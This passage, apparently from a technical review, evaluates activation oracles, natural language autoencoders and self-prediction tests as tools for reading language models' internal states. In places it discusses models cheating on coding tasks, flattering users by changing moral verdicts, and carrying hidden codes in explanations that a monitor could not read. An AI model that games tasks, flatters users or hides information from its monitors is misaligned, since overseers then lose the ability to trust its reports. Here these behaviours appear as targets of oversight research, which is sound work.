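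Choi and colleagues at Transluce took a different approach in 2026. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that they trained both to reconstruct input text and to predict that model's behaviour. Researchers can check the predictions by running the model, so this training rewards the oracle for information about what the model does as well as about its input.

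The same paper tested this oracle on five kinds of misbehaviour or bias, including cheating on coding tasks and changing an ethical judgement to please the user. The oracle's mean AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.776 for asking Qwen directly and 0.828 for a more capable model that read only the transcript. Access to activations did not make the oracle better than the more capable model. The paper's own method, which trains Qwen to answer questions about itself in a separate role, reached 0.907. The coding test had only 40 cases. Every test asked for a yes-or-no judgement, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate the oracle's longer explanations are.

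### How the wording affects the answer

An oracle receives the question as well as the activations, and the question can supply part of the answer. For example, "What is the secret word in this text?" presupposes that there is a secret and that it is a single word. This is reasonable in a test where the researchers already know both facts, but an evaluator studying an unfamiliar model does not know them. Karvonen and colleagues also observed that their oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty, often answered even when their confidence was low.

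Researchers also tend to report the wording that worked best. For each of the secret-keeping tests, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Huang and colleagues tried three questions about the disguised requests and kept the highest-scoring one for each method on each disguise. This treats the methods equally, but the scores are probably higher than an evaluator would get with the first question they tried.

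Answers to yes-or-no questions can also be biased. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question was. On a test for flattery, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, but an AUROC of 0.83. It tended to give "Yes" a higher score when the target had flattered the user, but not high enough to change the answer. An evaluator can therefore detect flattery better by comparing these scores across many transcripts than by reading the answers. For a single transcript, a "No" is very weak evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) similarly distinguishes the information in an activation from the information that an oracle can put into words.

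The order of the options can also affect an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed. If the oracle favours "evaluation" by 1.5 logits when "evaluation" comes last, and "deployment" by 0.5 logits when "deployment" comes last, averaging the two results removes the advantage of coming last and leaves a preference of 0.5 logits for "evaluation". But both versions of the question assume that the model has a belief about this, and averaging can't correct for that assumption.

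An evaluator can avoid suggesting an answer by asking a general question. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses ten prompts that ask the oracle to describe the information in the activations. The descriptions are noisy, so the judge accepts any that point clearly enough to the right topic. A judge this lenient could also accept irrelevant descriptions, so as a check, the judge for one planted quirk also graded descriptions of a model with a different quirk. Up to 6.4% of these passed when the oracle read activation differences from one layer, almost all because of a single prompt about intelligent machines. None passed when it read differences from a deeper layer.

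Answers to more pointed questions can be hard to interpret, as Huang and colleagues' study of refusals shows. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. The researchers asked the decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" About half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. The researchers looked for support among the concepts, and in 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal or formal contexts.

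They regard this as independent evidence because a separate process produced the labels. However, the same label also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for reasons unrelated to the law. It was also active in nearly every case, although the decoder mentioned liability in only about half of its answers. The question also offered only two options, and one of them, concern for "itself", naturally leads to talk of legal trouble.

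One way to check is to ask the same question about different activations. Bauer and colleagues made this swap test one of the goals of an experimental training method, which required the oracle's answer to change when the activations came from a meaningfully different context. The training had mixed results, but an evaluator can run the test on a finished oracle. In the refusal example, the evaluator would ask the same question about activations from harmless conversations. If the decoder mentioned liability just as often there, its answers about the harmful requests would be no evidence that legal concerns contributed to the refusals.

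## Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, with only a fixed instruction to describe the vector. Evaluators can use it when they worry that a question suggested its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and argue that such text is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. If an NLA's text describes the user as Russian when nobody has asked about languages, the idea can't have come from a question. NLAs are also useful at the start of an investigation, when researchers know that a model behaved oddly but don't know what to ask.

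NLAs also get around a shortage of training data. Oracles learn from questions with known answers, but nobody knows what most activations contain. Anthropic therefore counts an explanation as good if a second model can use it to rebuild the activation.

### From activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser, which turns the activation into text, is a complete copy. As with an oracle, the activation enters through a placeholder token in the prompt. In an NLA, it is scaled to a fixed length and then replaces the placeholder's embedding.

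The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation inside a fixed prompt. A learned transformation (multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector) then converts its activation on the last token into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor never receives the original activation or the text the target model was processing, so the explanation is its only information about the specific case.

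Training tries to make the average squared distance between the original and the estimate as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructor's estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations and explanations. The researchers first scale every activation to a length of 1, so only its direction matters. If the estimate also has length 1, the squared distance equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the training reward in this form.

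The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with that of a system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A cosine of 0.8 between activations and their estimates is a very different result from an FVE of 0.8. Suppose there are only two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor returns $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0.28, 0.96)$, each squared error is $0.04^2+0.28^2=0.08$, and the FVE is $1-0.08/0.5=0.84$. If it returns $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, each squared error is 0.4 and the FVE is only 0.2, although the cosine between each activation and its estimate is 0.8.

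### Summaries first, then reinforcement learning

Plain copies of the target model work poorly as starting points. The verbaliser has not been trained to take a later-layer activation in place of an embedding, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models with supervision, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut snippets of text at random points and recorded the target's activation on the last token. From the same snippet, Claude described the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next.

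One snippet about Korean history ended mid-name, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote in its summary that the next text had to complete "Joseon" and would probably describe a cabinet meeting. The verbaliser learned to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. Claude never saw the activations, so its summaries were informed guesses at their contents. This stage typically gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

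Further training has to improve the explanations without any example of a better one. An explanation consists of separate words, so the training software can't calculate directly how a small change in the verbaliser's weights would alter the error. It uses reinforcement learning instead, which in the version for open-weight models works as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation.
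2. The reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector.
3. Each explanation earns a higher reward the closer its vector is to the original activation.
4. The software adjusts the verbaliser to make the better explanations in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the new explanations, with the original activation as the correct answer.

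If four explanations of one activation led to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the verbaliser would become more likely to write the explanation with an error of 0.2 and less likely to write the one with an error of 0.4. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used this method for Qwen3-8B. They ran 500 rounds with 256 activations each and eight explanations per activation, or about a million explanations.

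Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps raised it by about the same amount. Their NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### What keeps the text readable

The loss compares vectors and does not depend on whether a person can read the explanation. If the reconstructor learned to map a string of gibberish to a particular direction, the gibberish would score as well as a clear sentence. Some early runs without the supervised start did degenerate into garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

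The supervised start trains the verbaliser to write English summaries, and a penalty during reinforcement learning helps to preserve this behaviour. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty grows as the verbaliser's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the supervised start. The penalty only slows this drift. Writing quality still fell steadily during training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably produce a private code.

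Readable text could also contain a hidden code. The choice between "big" and "large", for example, might give the reconstructor information that no human reader would notice. Researchers can test for this by changing the wording of an explanation while keeping its meaning, and measuring how far the FVE falls. A fall from 0.70 to 0.40 would suggest that much of the information was in the exact wording.

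Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the gap didn't widen during training. Rewriting the explanations to be coherent and condensing them to two or three sentences each caused a large fall, but both also removed content, so these falls are not clear evidence of a code.

An independent test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and also tested shuffling their words. The test measured the angle by which each change turned the reconstruction, as a percentage of the angle to the reconstruction for a different conversation. The median was 2.1% for rewording and 15.2% for shuffling. Shuffling also destroys grammar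 and some of the meaning, so the larger figure is weak evidence of a code in the word order. But about 5% of the rewordings moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and these could not be identified from their text. The outside model belonged to the same family as the NLA, so the test could have missed conventions that the whole family shares.

Denamganaï also reports Audrey Anurin's finding that one model's explanations remain usable by another model's reconstructor. Swapping reconstructors removed between 20% and 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning, so some of what the pairs learned evidently doesn't transfer. If each pair had used a wholly private code, the swap would have failed completely.

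Text can be readable and free of codes but still wrong. Zhang and Turner (2026) note in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that the loss requires neither accuracy nor legibility. According to Denamganaï's summary, they started one NLA from deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard start, but an LLM judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. Ordinary NLAs also produce invented details often enough that Anthropic's researchers read explanations for recurring themes.

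### What a higher FVE buys

A verbaliser could earn a high reward by copying the text the target was reading, because the reconstructor is nearly the same model as the target and would compute nearly the same activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanations are shorter than 500 tokens and many of the training texts are longer, so the verbaliser can't copy those in full, but it does sometimes quote whole sentences.

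Bazzani and Mossing gave a reconstructor only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A comparable NLA, which received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, reached about 0.8. On average, its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. An FVE in the usual range can therefore come largely from information about the last few words.

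On five tests with known answers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations became more informative as FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A model that read the full text would probably have done well on all five tests, so they are better for comparing stages of training than for showing what an NLA adds.

Bazzani and Mossing also found gains on all their tests, but only during the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLA kept improving at revealing the target's secret word in a version of the Taboo test, but it got worse at naming the method the target had used on a maths problem and at identifying the period in which a book was written. Reconstruction was still improving at that stage. They suggest that training replaces details that matter to an investigator with others that help more with reconstruction.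 The version with the highest FVE may therefore not be the most useful.

### An English prompt answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at the NLA's explanations, token by token, for a transcript in which Claude replied in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Claude seemed to have concluded that the user's first language was really Russian.

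The word "vodka" was still an obvious possible cause of the Russian response, so the researchers replaced it with "champagne". Claude again answered in Russian. This rules out the simplest explanation of what in the input caused the response, but it does not confirm the NLA's account of what Claude represented.

They then examined five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations mentioned the language of the reply long before Claude used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA was not naming foreign languages at random. But the count uses the NLA's own text, so it isn't independent evidence that Claude had formed a belief about the user.

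The researchers suspected a fault in the training data because the references to a language were persistent and began with little cause. Someone may have translated a Russian prompt into English, for example, but left the response in Russian. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to look for slight traces of a user's original language and reply in it. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

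The faulty data are the strongest of the three pieces of evidence because they exist whether or not the NLA's explanation is accurate. They also gave Anthropic something to correct. A better test of the cause would be to train one copy of the model with the faulty examples and another without them, and compare how often each switches language. That test would not show whether an investigator could have guessed the cause from the transcripts alone.

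### Changing a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse"

Anthropic's earlier work found that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes before it begins the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.6. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

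On its own, this is weak evidence of a plan. The verbaliser is a copy of Claude and could have guessed "rabbit" from a carrot and a line ending in "grab it". The researchers therefore tested whether changing the explanation could change the poem:

1. They edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited explanation into vectors.
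3. They subtracted the original's vector from the edited one's. Errors that both reconstructions share cancel out in this difference, $\Delta$.
4. They added the difference to Claude's own activation at the line break and let Claude write the second line.

The last step uses the formula

$$h \rightarrow h+\alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha=0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength or above, Claude no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. The researchers put the success rate at only about 50%. Some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

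They also tried replacing Claude's whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA worked at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An NLA covers a single layer, so one at the wrong depth may miss the representation that matters most.

The steering test provides causal evidence that the explanation alone can't. The researchers used the NLA's text to find a direction in Claude's activations that changes what Claude writes. This result doesn't fully establish that Claude had planned to write "rabbit", because a vector built from the word "mouse" might make "mouse" more likely anywhere. Adding the same vector at the end of an unrelated sentence would help to show whether it does.

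In another experiment, the researchers reduced this problem by changing only "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, which they take as evidence of a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and Claude responds as it would to a prompt containing the same statement. The vector affects the answer on either reading, but the experiment shows what Claude believed beforehand only if the researchers' reading is correct.

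### Chalnev's version

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same method. He trained a pair of models on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, with descriptions of up to 128 tokens. He started with supervised training on about 50,000 examples of question answering and text prediction instead of summaries. Reinforcement learning then brought the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations to about 0.8.

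The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev regards this as a check that the round trip works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description got the outline right but had Sarah giving away marbles.

Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes trained on the activations, and the probes did better on all six tests. A probe on the last token's activation identified the language of a text correctly 99.5% of the time, while a judge reading the descriptions was right 50.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. He suspected that training only on English caused the judge's low score, and training on several languages raised it to 78.5%.

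The clearest case of missing information was arithmetic. For problems such as "4 * 7 =", the descriptions never contained the exact answer when it had two digits, although a probe on the same activations identified the answer's first digit every time. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from an omission in the description that the model hasn't represented something. When the evaluator already knows what to look for, a probe is likely to be the better tool.

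### Trying NLAs and adapting them

Anyone can try two of Anthropic's NLAs on Neuronpedia, one for Gemma-3-27B and one for Llama-3.3-70B. A user chats with the model, clicks on a token and reads the explanation of its activation. The user can also edit either side of the conversation, such as by changing "cat" to "dog" in the model's reply, and see how the explanation changes. Researchers can run the same NLAs from their own programs or submit new ones for the site.

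Neuronpedia's staff also tried giving the verbaliser a feature from a sparse autoencoder in place of an activation. It sometimes wrote a reasonable label, although no one had trained it for this. When the staff tried the reverse, using the reconstructor to turn an existing label into a vector, the matches were almost always poor. They describe these trials as unscientific and don't know why the labelling works when it does.

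An NLA can also be the starting point for an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 verbaliser at four stages of its training and taught each version to answer questions. All four did better than an oracle trained directly from Opus 4.6, but verbalisers with more reinforcement learning didn't reliably make better oracles. Starting instead with a model trained to reproduce the text before an activation took less compute and often worked just as well. After two or three million examples of that training, though, some oracles ignored the question on one test and tried to reproduce the preceding text. The researchers conclude that an NLA is not yet the most practical way to train a good oracle.

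### What it costs to use an NLA

The Anthropic verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take

$$10{,}000 \times 500 = 5{,}000{,}000$$

generated tokens, or about 10,000 printed pages. A transcript of 100,000 tokens would need 50 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens. Neuronpedia's default limit for programs is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so a transcript of that length would take more than five hours there.

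Researchers can instead explain a sample of tokens. Explaining 50 tokens requires generating only about 25,000 tokens, but the sample can miss a short passage. If the relevant part makes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will all miss it about 61% of the time.

Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and explaining the average. With groups of 16, a 10,000-token transcript would need 625 explanations instead of 10,000. The best group size depends on what the evaluator is looking for. The secret word appeared mainly in explanations of the first token of the model's reply, so averaging obscured it. Signs that Qwen3-8B had invented a fact were spread over the whole invented passage, so averaging made them easier to find until the group became longer than the passage.

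Training also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning raised the Gemma-3-27B NLA's FVE from 0.38 to 0.71, but it took 1.5 days on 16 high-end GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. The activation oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B took 90 GPU-hours. Developers can reuse an NLA on several versions of a model, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* finds that an NLA loses little FVE on lightly fine-tuned copies. But FVE is an average, so it could stay high even if the NLA became much worse at describing the few activations that fine-tuning changed most.

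## Whether the explainer knows more than the transcript shows

Explaining every token of a transcript with an NLA takes a lot of compute, which is worthwhile only if the explanations contain information that an evaluator couldn't get by reading the transcript. An explainer with such information has privileged access to the target model.

An activation depends only on the text and the model's weights. If a model with weights $\theta$ has read the text $x$, its activation at a given layer and token is

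$$h = f_\theta(x)$$

Anyone who has both the text $x$ and the model's weights can compute $h$. A person reading the transcript has $x$ but lacks what the weights contribute, such as facts the model learned in training or how it interprets an ambiguous word. An explainer has privileged access only if its answers depend on what the weights contribute.

### Three shortcuts to a right answer

Suppose the target model is a shop's assistant, and a customer writes, "The kettle broke after two days and I want my money back." Before the target replies, a researcher gives its activations to an explainer and asks, "Is the assistant going to offer a refund?" The explainer answers yes, and the target does offer one. The explainer could have been right without reading a decision from the activations.

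| Shortcut | How it works in this example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Text inversion | The explainer recovers "I want my money back" from the activations and draws the obvious conclusion | Give the text to a model that has no activations, or keep the nearby words the same and change what came before them |
| The explainer's own knowledge | The explainer has learned that shops usually refund faulty goods | Remove the activations, or give the explainer and the target different knowledge |
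| Guessing from the question | The question mentions a refund, and "yes" is usually right | Ask the same question about unrelated activations, or compare the score with that of always giving the commonest answer |

If a model that isn't given the target's activations does as well as the explainer, the test doesn't show whether the explainer read the target's state or took a shortcut.

### Benchmarks that need no activations

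In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues applied these controls to tests that earlier researchers had used as evidence for their explainers. In these tests, the explainer had to give a fact about something named in the target's input, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. Li and colleagues examined Patchscopes, which needs no training, and a model trained on LatentQA.

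They then gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. Neither method with access to activations did better overall than this copy. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ordinary copy and the LatentQA model both averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the ordinary copy averaged 68%, the LatentQA model 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

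The researchers also checked whether text inversion could account for the explainers' scores. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from Llama's activations, then gave its reconstructions, errors included, to an ordinary Llama and asked it the same questions. It also averaged 64% over the six kinds of fact. The LatentQA model could therefore have got its scores on these tests just by recovering the text and answering from that, though it may work in some other way.

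The weakness lies in the choice of facts. Both models already know, for example, that Japan uses the yen.

### Giving the two models different knowledge

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people and trained target models on their biographies and interviews. They then gave the target questions about these people and asked the explainer for details such as a person's country of origin, favourite food or favourite sport. The explainer had never been given the biographies, so it could answer reliably only by getting the facts from the target's activations.

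The test had three versions. In one, the details fitted the names, so a person with a typically Italian name might come from Italy. The LatentQA model named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for an ordinary model that wasn't given the activations. On its own, this result would look like a success for the explainer.

In another version, the researchers shuffled the details so that they no longer fitted the names. The LatentQA model's accuracy fell to 3% on countries and was at most 8% on any of the six kinds of detail. Its answers matched the original details better than the ones the target had learned, so it was apparently describing a typical person with that name. Patchscopes reached 24% on sports and 27% on board games, but it gets one attempt for each layer of the explainer, and these categories have few likely answers.

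In the last version, both the names and the details were made up, and every method scored zero.

The researchers also reversed the arrangement, training the explainer but not the target on a new set of invented people. An explainer that reported only information contained in the target should have scored zero. The LatentQA model averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. When the target had been trained on the invented people too, the averages were 24% and 35%, so the explainers did no better when the target contained the information. Each kind of detail had at most ten possible values in these tests, so lucky guesses probably account for part of every score.

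These results don't show that a better explainer would have succeeded. A linear probe trained directly on the target's activations averaged only about 25% on the same details, so the information may have been hard for any method to extract. The researchers also used only models with about 8 billion weights.

Activation oracles, which appeared later, did somewhat better on a similar task. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues had not trained their oracles on the facts about fictional people, but the oracles sometimes gave the right details. This is evidence that an oracle can report some facts it did not learn in training, though most of its answers were still wrong.

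### Released oracles on safety-relevant tasks

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues tested the published oracles for Qwen3 models on questions a safety evaluator might ask. The answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the researchers asked an oracle 77 questions about 33 reasoning transcripts, an LLM judge classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. When pressed for details, the oracle often invented them. For one problem about arranging objects, it referred to the letters in "BANANA", which had nothing to do with the problem.

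The researchers then designed three tasks where recovering the nearby text would not help. The oracle did little or no better than chance on all three.

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the target's answer to a sum before the target wrote it. It kept answering "10" or "12", whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. The right number might still have ranked high among the oracle's less likely answers, which the researchers did not check thoroughly.
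- **Flattery.** The target had changed its verdict on a moral dilemma to suit the user, but its written reasoning never mentioned the user's opinion. Given the whole reply, the oracle distinguished these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60. This test had only ten cases of each kind.
- **Missing information.** The target worked on maths problems, some of which lacked a necessary measurement. The researchers found 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", and compared activations for the same words after complete and incomplete problems. The oracle gave the same classification both times in 53 of the 54 comparisons.

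The last task is the clearest test for text inversion because the words are identical and only the earlier context differs. An oracle that recovered only the words would give the same answer each time, and this one nearly always did.

The oracle did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, with about 10% of its answers both correct and specific. The researchers discarded cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300. In some of the successful cases, they then edited the target's earlier reasoning but kept the words at the tested point the same.

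In one of these cases, the target was checking that $17 \times 23 = 391$ with an algebraic identity, and the researchers changed this to a check of the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" stood immediately before the tested words. Every correct update in the experiment restated a keyword from that position, so the oracle may have recovered the phrase without knowing its role in the target's reasoning.

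Jakkli and colleagues found the second shortcut when they asked about topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The oracle supplied facts that the target had withheld, but it also did so without any activations, sometimes more readily than with them. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen, so it already had the facts, and its later training seems to have made it less likely to withhold them. Without testing the oracle with no activations, an evaluator could have reported that it had extracted hidden knowledge from the target.

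Some results did suggest that the oracle used the activations. The researchers added a "pirate" vector to the target's activations, too weakly to visibly change its writing. A model given only the text did not detect the change, but the oracle did. The oracle was also better than a text-only model at predicting the tokens before a given passage, with an F1 score of 45% compared with 19.5%. These tasks resemble the oracle's training, which consisted mostly of predicting nearby text.

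Jakkli and colleagues think the limitations can be fixed. They recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include tasks that control for text inversion and a run without activations. The closest thing to a reply from the oracle's developers is a paper by Bauer and colleagues on better training data, which largely accepts the complaints about vague and invented answers. Its authors include Adam Karvonen, the lead author of the original oracle paper, and Neel Nanda, who supervised the critical study.

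### Testing whether a model knows itself best

An explainer's own knowledge is a problem only where it differs from the target's. A copy of the target has the same knowledge and computes the same activations when it reads the transcript, so the target is an obvious candidate to explain itself.

Models are not naturally good at predicting their own behavior. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes a school maths problem to which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini did so in all 10. When they asked each model whether the statement would change its answer, both said it would not.

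A model whose answers rarely change can also score highly on such questions by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how much a model improves on guesses based only on the overall frequency of each outcome.

Even a model that beats the rule may be using general knowledge about how language models behave. A self-versus-cross test checks for this:

1. Researchers collect facts about how model A behaves, such as which edits to a prompt change its answer.
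2. They train a copy of A to predict some of these facts.
3. They train a different model, B, on exactly the same facts about A.
4. They ask both to predict facts about A that neither has seen.

If model A predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same evidence, this suggests that A has information the training data did not provide. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) made this comparison and found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than other models trained to predict it. The paper concluded that the models had privileged access to themselves.

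A simpler explanation is that a model predicts any model's answers, including its own, by working out what it would say itself. If model B would give the same answer as model A on 70% of questions, B will predict A's answers correctly about 70% of the time, and A will do so nearly always without examining anything inside itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a critique that found no advantage for a model predicting itself beyond what the similarity between models' answers would predict. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for how similar two models' predictions are. It also notes that Binder and colleagues had to fine-tune their models before the models showed strong signs of introspection.

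*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. But it doesn't treat this as evidence that a model is aware of its own processing.

The same question arises when models explain their behaviour in words. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanation of its answer helps a second model predict the first model's behaviour. The researchers then replaced the explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original model's explanations helped more in every model family, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. The paper interprets this as privileged self-knowledge. But two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, and an explanation that fits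 one may not fit the other, so similarity between the explainer and the model being explained could also produce this result.

### Training models to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the test from behaviour to internals. They trained several models to label features from Llama-3.1-8B, using labels from Neuronpedia as the correct answers. Each explainer was given a feature as a vector in its prompt and had to describe what activates that feature. The researchers then tested the explainers on whole activations, which were not in the training data.

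| Explainer | Agreement with the correct feature labels | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

An LLM judge scored the labels out of 100. The score on whole activations is the simulation score from OpenAI's neuron study, multiplied by 100.

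The target did much better than Qwen on whole activations, and better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, did as well as the target. Having similar activations apparently helped, and being the same model added nothing measurable. Li, Guo and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's.

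Part of the gap comes from how the vectors enter the explainer. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B have activations of a different length from the target's, so the researchers added a layer to translate between them. When this layer started from random values, the 70B model scored only 12.6 on whole activations. When they first trained the layer to match the two models' activations, the score rose to 33.8. A larger model can therefore score poorly as an explainer because of its translation layer.

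Two further tasks compared Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as explainers of Qwen3-8B. In one, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations on a prompt like "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether Qwen's output would change, and to what. Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

In the other task, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict the effect of removing the hint. As the explainer, Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training, and Llama was exactly right 58.1% of the time. This task involves no vectors, so a bad translation layer can't explain Llama's lower score. But a copy of Qwen can answer the question without the hint and will probably choose what the target would choose, while Llama has to learn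 which questions Qwen gets wrong, and how. The result shows that Qwen is useful for predicting Qwen, but not that the trained copy had learned to report a computation.

### No advantage on naturally occurring behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues ran the self-versus-cross test on more varied material from CHIVE, their pipeline for investigating model behaviour by editing prompts. Each question described an edit and asked whether it would substantially change how often a behaviour occurred, as with the parameter names that led Gemma to misread `randomNum`.

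They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each serving in turn as the target. For each target, they trained both models on the same 23,944 examples and tested them on about 1,400 to 1,500 new ones. The target did no better than the other model in either case. All four trained models came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the targets and read only the transcript.

Changes to Qwen during training probably don't explain the missing advantage. The answers in the training data describe the original Qwen, so if fine-tuning changed its behaviour, the fine-tuned Qwen would be predicting a slightly different model. But when Karvonen and colleagues did a separate run with a penalty that kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, its predictions did not improve.

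Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a benchmark of nine kinds of question, including how likely the model was to answer correctly and which part of a prompt mattered most. Reinforcement learning improved overall scores in three families of open-weight models, with some transfer to kinds of question not used in training. In comparisons between models, the model answering about itself did not consistently have an advantage, so Zeng and colleagues describe the improvement as better prediction of behaviour rather than direct evidence of introspection.

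### An observer inside the target model

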